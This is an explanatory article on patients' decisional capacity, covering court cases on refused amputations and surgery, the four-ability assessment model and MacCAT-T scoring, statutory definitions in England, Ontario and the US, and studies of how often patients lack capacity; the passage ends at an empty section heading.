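# Decisional capacity: how much competence a person needs to hold authority over medical and AI-advised decisions

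## What gives a patient the final say over treatment?

Decisional capacity is the ability to make a particular medical decision, at a particular time, well enough that other people must respect it. In most Western countries, an adult who has this ability has the final say, even when doctors and relatives think the choice is a mistake. When an adult lacks it, a surrogate decides instead, often a relative but sometimes a guardian or a judge. Assessors check whether the patient can understand the information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it, and express a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the idea developed alongside informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century, in response to doctors and researchers who routinely decided for other people. Once patients began to decide for themselves, hospitals and courts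 needed a fair way to tell who was able to.

In April 1978 doctors in Arlington, Massachusetts, advised Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow with diabetes and a gangrenous foot, to have her leg amputated without delay. Surgeons had removed a toe in 1974 and part of the foot in 1977. Candura agreed to the amputation, then withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation. In May she again agreed and then changed her mind. She had been unhappy since her husband's death, did not want to burden her children or live as an invalid, doubted that the operation would cure her, and did not fear dying. Her daughter, Grace Lane, asked a probate judge to appoint her temporary guardian with power to consent on her mother's behalf, and the judge did.

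The Massachusetts Appeals Court, in *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), reversed the order and held that the decision was Mrs Candura's to make, "wise or unwise". The judges accepted that her sense of time was distorted and her train of thought wandered. But what mattered was whether she understood that in rejecting the amputation she was choosing death over life, and nobody had shown that her confusion affected that understanding. The judges also noted that nobody had questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent.

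When a patient is found to lack capacity, someone else makes the decision. In 2025 BV, a 64-year-old Englishman, refused to let surgeons remove a kidney with a tumour that his doctors thought 95% likely to be malignant. They estimated an 80% chance that surgery alone would cure him, and did not expect him to live more than two or three years without it. BV knew he probably had cancer and could repeat his options. He also believed that he had lived with a cancer in his groin since the age of 28 and that prayer had kept it harmless, though his medical records showed no such cancer. The Court of Protection, which rules on capacity in England and Wales and decides for adults who lack it, found in *Re BV (Medical Treatment) (Renal Cancer; Nephrectomy)* (2025) that he could not use or weigh what his doctors told him. The judge consented on his behalf and authorised staff to restrain him if necessary.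 Surgeons operated successfully three days after the hearing.

### Consent, and two words for one ability

Capacity is one of four conditions that health professionals commonly check before they accept a patient's consent as valid. The patient must have capacity, the doctor must disclose the relevant information, the patient must understand it, and the patient must choose voluntarily. Capacity differs from understanding because it is an ability, whereas the understanding that consent requires is what the patient has actually taken in. If a surgeon rushes through the risks in jargon, a quick-witted patient who agrees without understanding them has capacity but has not given valid consent.

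Under English law, a doctor who operates on a capable patient without consent commits a criminal assault, even with good intentions, as the Court of Protection explained in *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014). The patient does not have to justify a refusal to anyone.

Writers use both "capacity" and "competence" for the ability to decide, and many treat the words as interchangeable, which they roughly are for medical decisions. In Britain the legal term is "capacity". In the United States it was traditionally "competence", though Pope (2025), in *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, reports that most state laws now refer to "incapacity". The popular rule of thumb that clinicians assess capacity and judges rule on competence therefore does not fit everywhere. Pope finds it more useful to separate clinical capacity, which a health professional judges, from legal capacity,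 which an adult keeps until a judge takes it away. A physician who has found that a patient lacks clinical capacity often still may not override the patient's stated preference unless a court agrees. Most cases never reach a court, though, and the clinician's assessment stands unless someone challenges it.

### Working assumptions

Assessors start by presuming that an adult has capacity. In the United States, this presumption generally begins at 18. In England and Wales, it is the first principle of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, and anyone who disputes a patient's capacity must show that the patient more likely than not lacks it.

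Experienced clinicians can wrongly expect patients to prove their capacity. JB, the patient in the *Heart of England* case, was a 62-year-old woman with schizophrenia whose doctors wanted to amputate her leg after gangrene had destroyed the foot. One psychiatrist counted it against her that she was "unable to clearly show" that she had considered the risk of worsening infection and death. Another wrote that "one needs to be certain of her capacity". The judge, Peter Jackson, pointed out that neither statement fitted the burden and standard of proof, and he found that JB could decide for herself.

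The presumption of capacity would mean little if most people failed the test for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats inclusiveness as a constraint on any theory of capacity, so a theory is wrong if it doesn't count most ordinary adults as having capacity most of the time. Outside hospitals, adults with ordinary reasoning ability make nearly all their own choices, including harmful ones. A much higher standard for medical decisions would take away a freedom they have everywhere else.

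Capacity is also specific to the decision. In Pope's examples, someone with fairly severe cognitive deficits may be able to decide about having an intravenous line, or to name a trusted person as surrogate, but not to decide about joining a clinical trial. Capacity varies with time and setting too, since a drug that makes a patient drowsy wears off between doses, and a person with dementia may think more clearly in a familiar room. Doctors therefore no longer regard general screening tests as tests of capacity, including those that have patients name where they are and count back from 100 in sevens. Under the English Act, people must also get practical help, including explanations in simple language or with pictures, before anyone concludes that they cannot decide.

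Decisions can be divided too finely when assessing capacity. JB lacked capacity over treatment for her schizophrenia, an illness she did not believe she had, but she could still decide about her leg. When her own representative argued that the court should consider only her capacity to consent to a below-knee amputation, the judge refused. Splitting the decision by type of operation would have narrowed the scope of her capacity and could have led to a new assessment every time the surgeons changed their plan.

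Patients understand and reason about treatment to varying degrees, but the judgment of whether they have capacity is all-or-nothing, because someone must have the final say on whether the surgeon operates. As a result, two patients whose abilities barely differ may fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and only one of them keeps authority over the decision.

An unusual choice does not prove incapacity. Doctors once inferred incapacity whenever a patient rejected a treatment they thought beneficial, and the principle of value neutrality is a reaction to that habit. A patient might refuse a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, or decide after years of dialysis, with no prospect of a transplant, that death is better than going on. Most people in either position would choose differently, but the disagreement is about values and is not evidence of a mental defect. The standard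 solution is to assess how the patient reached the decision rather than the decision itself. The assessor checks whether the choice fits the patient's own beliefs and priorities.

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert described a patient with severe depression who refused electroconvulsive therapy, the only remaining treatment, because she was terrified of it. She had consented to it once before, and it had helped. Her refusal was consistent with what she now cared about most, so she would pass a test that examined only her reasoning process. But Culver and Gert thought the choice so harmful that she should count as incompetent, and they proposed identifying such cases by how most reasonable people would judge them.

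Their example is hard, but the proposed remedy is worse than the problem. Most reasonable people may agree to tolerate a familiar religious objection, but they disagree about how much suffering justifies giving up dialysis. A patient with rare values would be subject to the majority's judgment in just the cases where she most needed protection from it. Clinicians have settled on the process approach, though some philosophers still consider the question open.

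A diagnosis doesn't prove incapacity either. In *Re C*, an English case of 1994, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, refused to have a gangrenous foot amputated. The judge found that his illness had not been shown to prevent him from understanding the treatment, and barred surgeons from amputating without his written consent. Under the English test, the court first asks whether the person is unable to make the decision, and only then whether an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the cause. In BV's case, the judge found that both were true.

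### Two ways to go wrong

One possible error is to override a person who could have decided. In 1990, emergency staff at Massachusetts General Hospital forcibly put a breathing tube into Catherine Shine during an asthma attack. After her death a parent sued, and a jury found for the doctor and the hospital. In *Shine v Vega*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered a new trial because doctors need a competent patient's consent even when her life is in danger, and the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on her competence.

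The opposite error is to abandon a person to the results of a choice he was never able to make. The presumption of capacity can do this damage if officials use it as an excuse not to check whether someone can decide. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) describes a case in which a London council assessed a man's need for social care without assessing his capacity. A judge upheld this because of the presumption, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a suitably qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its assessment of needs.

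Raising the threshold for capacity protects more people but also takes decisions away from more people who could have made them, so no threshold removes both dangers. Two psychiatrists disagreed about whether Mrs Candura was competent, although the Massachusetts Appeals Court observed that the underlying facts were not really in dispute. Dr Zeckel, who thought her competent, explained that he preferred to give people the benefit of the doubt and that his colleague was more protective. Dr Kelley, who thought her incompetent, agreed that the difference was philosophical and said he had spent his life trying to keep people alive. They disagreed at least partly about which mistake is worse, and further examination of the patient could not have resolved that.

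### After a finding of incapacity

If capacity might return, clinicians should first try to restore it, since delirium, intoxication and severe depression can be temporary. If that fails, American clinicians turn to the agent the patient named in a power of attorney for health care, or to another surrogate that state law recognises. In an emergency with no surrogate available, they presume consent unless they find evidence against it, such as a "do not resuscitate" bracelet.

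Relatives have a weaker position in England. Whoever decides must act in the patient's best interests, which means considering the patient's wishes, beliefs and values and consulting the family where practicable, but the family has no veto. In March 2026 the Court of Protection, in *Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust v AS & Anor* (2026), approved palliative care without tube feeding for an 83-year-old woman after a massive stroke. Her family opposed the plan, and before the stroke she had signed a statement asking for any treatment that would prolong her life. The judge accepted medical evidence that a feeding tube was unlikely to prolong her life and might shorten it.

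A patient who lacks the capacity to make a treatment decision can still influence it. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing psychotic illness opposed the amputation of his foot, though he would soon die without it. The judge found that he lacked capacity but still refused to let surgeons operate against his will. He wrote that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights. While a capable patient's views are decisive, an incapable patient's views are weighed with all the other considerations and may count for very little or, as in Mr B's case, a great deal.

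Even a patient with the final say can receive only treatment that doctors are willing to give. This limit came up in the case of Robert Barnor, a 68-year-old man with severe brain damage, whose hospital stopped his dialysis as a "clinical decision" over his family's protests. In *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that every treatment decision about an incapacitated adult must be a best-interests decision, and that the health service must take an unresolved dispute about life-sustaining treatment to court. But the court cannot compel doctors to provide treatment they consider inappropriate. Mr Barnor died before the best-interests hearing. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* finds the ruling hard to reconcile with an earlier Supreme Court decision that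 people without capacity cannot demand more than people with it. Hill Dickinson's *Townsend v Epsom* (2026) reported in April that the Supreme Court had been asked for permission to appeal.

### Capacity is not expertise

None of these rules requires patients to be able to do their doctors' work. Capacity is the ability to decide whether to accept what an expert proposes, which is different from task skill, the ability to perform the expert's task, such as diagnosing gangrene or choosing where to cut. JB had signed a consent form for an amputation above the knee, but the hospital came to court proposing one through the knee and then switched to one below the knee. JB could not have resolved that technical question and did not have to. The Court of Protection required only "a broad, general understanding" of the nature, purpose and effects of the surgery, of the kind expected of the population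 at large. The judge added that even her doctors would not claim to understand every piece of information about her situation.

The man in *Re C* had delusions of an international career in medicine in which he had never lost a patient. He was entirely wrong about his medical skill, but he kept the right to refuse an amputation.

Expertise does not guarantee capacity. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) summarises the case of LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and gangrene in her fingers and toes. LE wanted to live but believed that the dead tissue was "dirt" that she could wash off. She lacked capacity, and the judge authorised the amputation. A vascular surgeon who held the same belief about her own hands could be just as unable to decide about her treatment, even if she treated other patients well.

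## What are the four abilities, and how is each tested?

In 1977 the psychiatrist Loren Roth, the lawyer Alan Meisel and the sociologist Charles Lidz sorted the tests of competence then in use into five kinds. Some assessors asked only whether the patient had stated a choice. Others asked whether the choice was reasonable, whether the patient had rational reasons for it, whether she was able to understand the treatment, or whether she actually understood it. The same person could pass one test and fail another. For example, a patient who agrees to everything has stated a choice but may not understand the treatment. Roth and his colleagues compared the search for a single test to the search for the Holy Grail.

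In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso reduced the legal standards for capacity to four related skills: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and handling information rationally. They left out whether the choice was reasonable, so a patient could no longer fail merely for making an odd choice. According to *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (2023), clinicians took up the four skills quickly, probably because few American states had a legal definition of capacity that could conflict with them. In 1998 Grisso and Appelbaum published *Assessing Competence to Consent to Treatment*, a book that explains how a patient can fail on each skill, and an accompanying structured interview.

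*Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) advises family doctors to check for communication problems, and then for treatable causes of incapacity, before testing any of the four abilities. Poor hearing, a language barrier or the doctor's own jargon can make a capable patient look incapable. Treatable causes include infection, low oxygen and drug side effects. Most patients show all four abilities in ordinary conversation and need no further assessment. Reasons to look closer include refusing an obviously beneficial treatment and agreeing to a risky procedure without seeming to think about it. Doctors tend to overlook the second reason. For example, nobody questioned Mrs Candura's competence while she was agreeing to have her leg amputated.

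### Expressing a choice

To test whether a patient can communicate a choice, the assessor asks what she wants to do. She can answer in speech, in writing or by blinking, and she fails only if she cannot communicate a decision by any means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of some people with strokes or locked-in syndrome, a condition that paralyses almost the whole body but leaves the person conscious. Such a patient may understand her illness, believe her doctors and have made up her mind, but nobody can find out what she has decided. A device that tracks eye movements could give her capacity without changing how she thinks.

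Changing one's mind counts as a failure only if the reversals come so often that clinicians cannot act on any choice. Mrs Candura twice agreed to her amputation and twice withdrew her consent, and the court still treated her refusal as a decision.

Patients who can speak but won't are a harder problem. Appelbaum and Grisso thought it "clearly wrong" to conclude that someone who wilfully refuses to communicate a choice is unable to communicate one. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* reports that many practitioners now use their model to reach that conclusion anyway.

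### Understanding

Understanding means grasping the basic facts: what is wrong, what the doctors propose, what good and harm it might do, and what will probably happen without it. Barstow and colleagues suggest open questions, such as asking "What are the options for your situation?" and how likely the treatment is to work. Patients should answer in their own words, since saying "yes, I understand" proves very little and repeating the explanation word for word may show only a good memory. The judge in JB's case held that grasping the gist is enough. A patient fails if she still cannot give the gist after a clear explanation and a second attempt.

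Understanding can fail by itself, but it rarely does, because a person cannot apply or weigh a fact she has never taken in. Suppose a man with early dementia is deciding whether to take a blood thinner. He accepts that he has an irregular heartbeat and could have a stroke. He compares the tablets with doing nothing and prefers the tablets, because a stroke killed his brother. But after three explanations in plain language, he still cannot say that the drug might make him bleed. His beliefs are true and his choice follows from them, but he is missing one of the main facts.

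### Appreciation

A patient can understand everything a doctor says without believing that any of it applies to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with dementia, based on a case published in 1984, whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat that her feet are gangrenous and that the surgeons think she may die without the operation, but she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She would pass a test of whether she understood the information, even though she treats it only as the surgeons' opinion.

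The assessor therefore has to test appreciation by asking what the patient believes. Barstow and colleagues recommend prompts such as "Tell me what you really believe about your medical condition", and they also suggest asking what she thinks will actually happen to her with and without the treatment. They give the example of an 88-year-old woman who lives alone and is in hospital after a fall. She cannot get out of bed without help, but she refuses to go to a rehabilitation unit and wants to go home. They judge that she may understand her options but does not realise that going home will lead to harm. Their judgment is plausible if someone has asked her how she expects to get out of bed at home. If she knew that she would probably fall again and preferred that to an institution, she would appreciate her situation.

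A religious refusal can look like a failure of appreciation. A Jehovah's Witness who turns down a blood transfusion may agree with her doctor on every medical fact, including that she is likely to die, so she does not fail appreciation. A Christian Scientist who thinks that only prayer can heal him is closer to the woman with gangrene, because he rejects the medical facts themselves. Grisso and Appelbaum's solution was to look at the source of the disbelief. It counts against the patient if he has lost touch with reality, but not if it comes from his religion or culture. An assessor can ask whether he held the belief before he fell ill and whether other members of his church share it. BV, the man with the kidney tumour, also relied on prayer, but his belief that he had a cancer in his groin did not come from any church.

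Sometimes the origin of a belief is hard to establish. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* criticizes the 1988 criteria for treating a patient whose distrust of medicine is a psychotic delusion the same as one who has sincerely rejected science all his life. Assessors may also struggle to tell a cancer patient with a cognitive impairment from one in adaptive denial, who shuts out the diagnosis to avoid being overwhelmed by it. The criticism is fair if the four skills are treated only as a checklist. It applies less to the 1998 book, which told clinicians to ask where a belief came from, though that advice helps only when someone knows the patient's history.

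Some philosophers want appreciation to include more than belief. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought a patient should also be able to imagine what it would be like to live with each outcome, and use this in deciding. Imagining life with one leg would help a person decide about an amputation, but psychologists have repeatedly found that most people are bad at predicting how future events will make them feel. If capacity required this skill, most patients and doctors might lack capacity.

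### How far must a patient agree with the doctor?

The best-known legal dispute about appreciation concerned a Canadian who called himself Professor Starson. He had no formal training in physics but had published several papers in the field, one with a Stanford physicist. Since 1985 he had been in and out of mental hospitals, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. He was in an Ontario hospital after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. His psychiatrists proposed antipsychotic drugs, mood stabilisers and other medication. He refused all of it but was willing to have psychotherapy.

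To be capable under Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act*, a person must be able both to understand the information relevant to the decision and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or failing to decide. In January 1999, a tribunal of a psychiatrist, a lawyer and a member of the community found Starson incapable, reasoning that his denial of his illness was "almost total" and that he did not appreciate the consequences of refusing the drugs. A judge overturned the finding. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld her decision, as did the Supreme Court of Canada, by six votes to three, in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003).

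The nine judges largely agreed about the law. A patient does not have to accept the diagnosis, and the wisdom of his choice is irrelevant. The test is about ability, so if a patient fails to appreciate a risk because no one told him about it, that does not show he is incapable.

Justice Major, writing for the majority, held that a patient need not call his condition an illness as long as he can recognise that it may be affecting him. Starson had told the tribunal that he had "exhibited the symptoms of these labels that you give". He also said he would stay in hospital for therapy even if he were free to leave. He knew the drugs were supposed to slow his brain down, and that was his main objection to them. He said being normal would be so boring that "it would be like death", and that every drug he had tried had interfered with his thinking. The tribunal criticised him for not appreciating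 that his condition might get worse, but nobody at the hearing had asked him about this, and its members had not considered whether his disorder caused any failure to appreciate it. The majority thought the members had let their own view of his best interests influence the finding.

Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, thought the tribunal had plenty of evidence for its conclusion. When a psychiatrist raised the benefits of medication, Starson replied "None exist", and he said rejecting it carried no risk. He expected to go back to a life "even better than it was before". In her view, a man who notices his symptoms but does not see them as a problem that treatment might address cannot relate the treatment to himself. She thought asking him about deterioration would have been pointless, because he denied that his condition harmed him. She added that judges should leave a tribunal's conclusion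 alone if the evidence can reasonably support it.

The majority had the stronger case on the most important point. Starson refused the drugs chiefly because of what they did to his mind, and he could have refused for the same reason even if he had fully accepted the diagnosis. His claim that medication has no benefits is harder to defend, and the dissent would be persuasive if he had refused for that reason. But he also said that people who think medication helps them should take it, and his own experience of it had been miserable. One of his psychiatrists put the response rate for this class of drugs at only 60%. The doctors had not asked him an obvious question, though they had to prove that he was incapable.

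### Reasoning

Reasoning is the ability to use the facts and one's own values to reach a choice. Assessors ask the patient which considerations matter most to her and how she is weighing the advantages and disadvantages. They want to know whether she can compare the options and whether her choice follows from the reasons she gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorists have probably left the standard vague beyond these criteria on purpose, because a precise and demanding standard of rationality would risk excluding most people.

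Barstow and colleagues illustrate a failure of reasoning with a 56-year-old man who has schizophrenia, diabetes and an infected leg ulcer. His thinking is disorganised, he hears voices, and he refuses treatment and says the government is trying to kill him. He very likely lacks capacity, but he is a poor example of failed reasoning because he also fails appreciation if his fear of the government stops him from believing what the doctors say about his leg.

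A patient who failed only at reasoning would have accurate beliefs but make a choice that was not connected to them. Suppose a woman with a broken hip describes surgery and bed rest correctly and accepts that she has to choose between them. She says that walking again matters more to her than anything else, but she chooses bed rest, which she has just said will leave her unable to walk. When the assessor points this out, she repeats both statements and sees no problem. If she had said that she was terrified of the anaesthetic, the assessor could have considered that reason, and even a weak reason can be enough.

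### Scoring an interview with the MacCAT-T

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which Grisso and Appelbaum published in 1998, is a structured interview that takes about 20 minutes. The assessor first notes the patient's diagnosis, the recommended treatment, its main benefits and risks, and the alternatives. She explains these a few facts at a time, asks the patient to put them in his own words, and explains again whatever he missed. She also asks whether he has any reason to doubt that he has the disorder, once she has described it, and whether he thinks the treatment might do him some good, once she has described that. The patient then says which option he prefers and why, works out how the options would affect his everyday life, and makes a final choice.

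The assessor gives 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for an inadequate one. When a part of the understanding scale covers several facts, the assessor averages their ratings. The scores in the last column below are for an invented patient, Mrs Hale, who is 74 and has gangrene in one foot.

| Ability | What the assessor rates, at up to 2 points each | Maximum | Mrs Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
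| Understanding | The disorder; the treatment; its benefits and risks | 6 | 5 |
| Appreciation | Whether she accepts that she has the disorder; whether she accepts that treatment might help her | 4 | 3 |
| Reasoning | Naming consequences; comparing options; working out everyday effects; choosing in line with her own reasons | 8 | 7 |
| Expressing a choice | Stating a choice | 2 | 2 |

Mrs Hale's surgeon recommends amputating below the knee. The alternative is antibiotics and dressings, but these will probably fail, and she will then die. She describes the disease and the operation correctly, and she knows surgery would probably save her life. But even after a second explanation, she does not mention that the operation could kill her. She therefore scores 2 for the benefit and 0 for the risk, which average to 1. She agrees that her toes are dead but thinks the rest of the foot looks better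 this week and may recover, so she scores 1 out of 2 for appreciating the disorder. She accepts that the operation could help her.

She still refuses it. She says that with one leg she could not climb the stairs to her flat and would end up in a nursing home, whereas with the dressings she can stay where she is. Her reasoning earns full marks for naming consequences, comparing the options and consistency. She loses a point because, when asked, she cannot think of anything in her everyday life that would change if she kept the foot.

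Her scores add up to 17 out of 20, but the MacCAT-T has no total score because a total can hide a failure that ought to decide the case. Another patient could also reach 17 with full marks for understanding, reasoning and choice but only 1 out of 4 for appreciation, because he insists that his black foot is healthy. The individual scales have no pass mark either, since the amount a patient needs to grasp depends on the decision. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health* that the scores cannot establish capacity directly. Clinicians have to combine them with the patient's diagnosis and history.

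Mrs Hale's three lost points differ in importance. It hardly matters that she overlooked the danger of the operation, because she is refusing it. Her hope that the foot will recover could matter a great deal, because her refusal may depend on it. The simplest way for the assessor to find out is to ask what she would want if the foot did not recover. If she would still rather die at home than live in a nursing home, her refusal does not depend on the false hope, and she has a strong claim to make the decision herself.

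But suppose she says that in that case they should take the leg off. Her refusal then depends on a mistake, and the assessor has to find out why she is making it, as the majority in Starson's case required. Perhaps nobody has shown her the foot without its dressing. If she looks at it, listens to the explanation and changes her mind, she was able to appreciate her situation all along. If she looks at dead tissue and still says it is getting better, the assessor has good evidence that she is not able to. Two careful assessors could still disagree about a patient who looks, hesitates and says she supposes the doctors know best.

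Among other instruments, Barstow and colleagues favour the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a guided interview that also concerns the actual decision. In a large study, a finding of incapacity was 8.5 times as common among patients who lacked capacity as among those who had it (a likelihood ratio of 8.5). The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test is quick but measures capacity in general, so it is less useful for assessing a decision about a particular treatment. Tests of memory and orientation help only when scores are high or low. On the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination, a score below 20 makes incapacity more likely and a score of 25 or above makes it unlikely.

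Di Fazio and colleagues designed the Evaluation of Informed Consent to Treatment (EICT) because they saw the MacCAT-T's focus on one decision as a limitation. Their interview covers how a patient usually deals with health problems. Its scores correlated well with MacCAT-T scores in 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. They designed it partly for Italian judges, who must specify the areas of life in which a person needs a court-appointed supporter. A general measure is useful for that purpose, but not for a surgeon who needs a patient's consent to a specific operation.

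### What the statutes require

Statutes differ in which of the four abilities they include. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person cannot make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works, leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision by any means. Any one of these inabilities is enough. The Act does not mention appreciation, so English judges consider a patient's disbelief under the abilities it does list. In one case, the judge treated BV's disbelief as an inability to use or weigh what the doctors had told him.

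Ontario's statute, by contrast, mentions appreciation but not reasoning. The majority in the Supreme Court of Canada added reasoning by holding that a patient must be able to weigh the foreseeable risks and benefits. The statutory test does not require a mental impairment, though the majority did look for a mental disorder as the cause of any failure to appreciate.

In 1977, Idaho became the first American state to define capacity for health care. Its law allowed a patient to consent if the doctor thought he had enough "intelligence and awareness". According to *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards*, 41 states and the District of Columbia had a statutory definition by 2023. Ten of these 42 definitions include three or four of Appelbaum and Grisso's criteria, 23 include two, six include one, and three include none. The most common criterion is communicating a choice,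 which 30 definitions require. Only South Carolina and Utah explicitly required rational or reasoned thinking. The full clinical test is therefore stricter than most state statutes, and a doctor who finds a patient incapable only because she reasons badly may have little support in the text of state law.

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws for the states, has tried twice to standardise the definition. Its 1993 model required the ability to understand the significant benefits, risks and alternatives and to make and communicate a decision. Its *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* requires a person to understand the nature and consequences of the decision, including its main risks and benefits, and to be "willing and able to communicate a decision". The person may have help from technology or from people they trust.

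| | England, 2005 | Ontario, 1996 | US model law, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Able to understand and retain | Able to understand | Understands nature and consequences |
| Appreciation | Not separate | Able to appreciate consequences | Not separate |
| Reasoning | Able to use or weigh | Not separate | Not mentioned |
| Choice | Able to communicate by any means | Not mentioned | Willing and able to communicate |
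| Mental impairment | Required | Not in the statutory test | Not required, but the assessor records the cause |

Small differences in wording could change the outcome for some patients. If "willing" is read literally, a patient who understands everything but refuses to discuss it lacks capacity under the American model law, an inference that Appelbaum and Grisso rejected. The model law also requires that the patient *understands*, whereas Ontario requires only that she be *able to* understand. If her doctor has explained the treatment badly, she is still capable in Ontario, but under a literal reading of the model law she is not capable until someone explains it properly. The woman with gangrenous feet might be found capable in a state that adopts the model law's definition, depending on whether the court thought that understanding a decision's consequences includes believing that they will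 happen to oneself.

The 2023 model law has more careful rules on who may find a patient incapable and how the patient can challenge the finding. A physician or psychologist must examine the patient at the time and record the cause, extent and probable duration of the incapacity. States may extend this power to suitably trained nurses, physician assistants and social workers. The patient can object by telling a health professional responsible for her care. Clinicians must then treat her as capable unless she withdraws the objection, a second professional confirms the finding, a court rules against her, or she needs a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm. A second professional's confirmation is not enough if others want to use the finding to withhold life-sustaining treatment she is asking for. A court can find her incapable only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher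 standard than the balance of probabilities used in England and Ontario.

States are free to ignore or amend a model law, and only seven adopted the 1993 version. At least three had adopted its successor by late 2026. Delaware's governor signed it in September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024), and it took effect a year later. Utah was second, according to the Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025), and its version took effect on 1 January 2026. Oklahoma followed in May 2026 with its own changes, described in the Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). One bars clinicians from withholding food and liquids needed to sustain life unless the patient's advance directive specifically says so. Hawaii still has the 1993 version, and a bill to replace it failed in 2026.

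## How many people fall below the standard, and do assessors notice?

Very few healthy older people lack the capacity to decide about medical treatment, but a large minority of hospital patients do. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) combined 58 studies, 35 of them from psychiatric settings. The table gives the averages from both reviews. Its figures for Alzheimer's disease and learning disabilities are from the first review, as quoted by Barstow and colleagues.

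| Group | Share lacking capacity | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy older people | 2.8% | Sessums and colleagues |
| Medical inpatients | 26% | Sessums and colleagues |
| Patients in medical settings | 34% | Lepping and colleagues |
| Patients in psychiatric settings | 45% | Lepping and colleagues |
| People with Alzheimer's disease, all stages | 54% | Sessums and colleagues |
| People with learning disabilities | 68% | Sessums and colleagues |

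Only about one healthy older person in 36 falls below the threshold, so it must be fairly low, which fits the presumption of capacity. On a medical ward, though, that presumption is wrong for between a quarter and a third of patients. Lepping and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between medical and psychiatric settings, so incapacity is not mainly a psychiatric problem. Diagnosis is also an unreliable basis for judging capacity, since nearly half of the people with Alzheimer's disease and almost a third of those with learning disabilities had capacity (last two rows).

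### Why the rates vary so much

Researchers get different rates from similar wards partly because they count different people. In a 2004 study, researchers tried to assess 302 consecutive patients on acute medical wards. Seventy-two were unconscious, severely cognitively impaired or unable to express a choice, and another 71 refused to take part or spoke no English. Of the 159 patients interviewed, 31% lacked capacity. Counting the 72 who were too ill to interview as lacking capacity, and the other 71 as having it, raises the rate to about 40% of all 302 patients.

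The rate also depends on where researchers put the threshold. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, which concerned consent to research, 84% of the patients fell short on at least one ability when the researchers set the pass mark by the scores of normal subjects, and 62% of the same patients did when experts set it. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much wider gap in an Irish sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients. Only four lacked capacity under a rule that failed patients with almost no points on the MacCAT-T, compared with 75 under the criteria in Irish law.

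Marcó-García and colleagues also describe a sample in which the share of psychiatric patients who lacked capacity fell from 24% at admission to 5% at follow-up. In other samples, about 76% of involuntary patients had low capacity to decide about their treatment, compared with 30% of voluntary patients. Across all the studies in the review, the rate of incapacity ranged from below 2% to 87%. The reviewers still concluded that most psychiatric inpatients can make treatment decisions, which is consistent with Lepping's average of 45% who cannot. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a lower median of 29% from an earlier review.

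Hospital records cover only the patients whom somebody decided to assess. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* examined the records of more than 17,000 people admitted to a large mental health trust in South London. The proportion whom clinicians found incapable fell significantly over the years in which the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* came into use. The researchers suspect that clinicians at first assessed capacity mainly when it was obviously missing, and later assessed it routinely. If so, the fall doesn't mean that patients became more capable.

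The overall rate of impairment among people with depression doesn't show which abilities are impaired. Grisso and Appelbaum's 1995 MacArthur study included 92 inpatients with major depression, and *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) summarises the results. Twenty-two of the 92 were impaired on at least one of the three abilities scored. Eleven were impaired in appreciation, seven in reasoning and five in understanding, so a doctor who checked only understanding would have missed 17 of the 22.

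Assessors must still judge whether such an impairment matters for the decision, and their judgments vary too. Hindmarch and colleagues cite a sample of 67 inpatients with depression in which clinicians using the MacCAT-T judged that 31% lacked capacity. In another sample, doctors relying on unstructured judgment thought only one of 35 depressed inpatients was unable to consent to drug treatment. The two groups of patients may have differed in how ill they were, but such a large gap suggests the doctors without a structured method were also more lenient.

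### What patients understand when they consent

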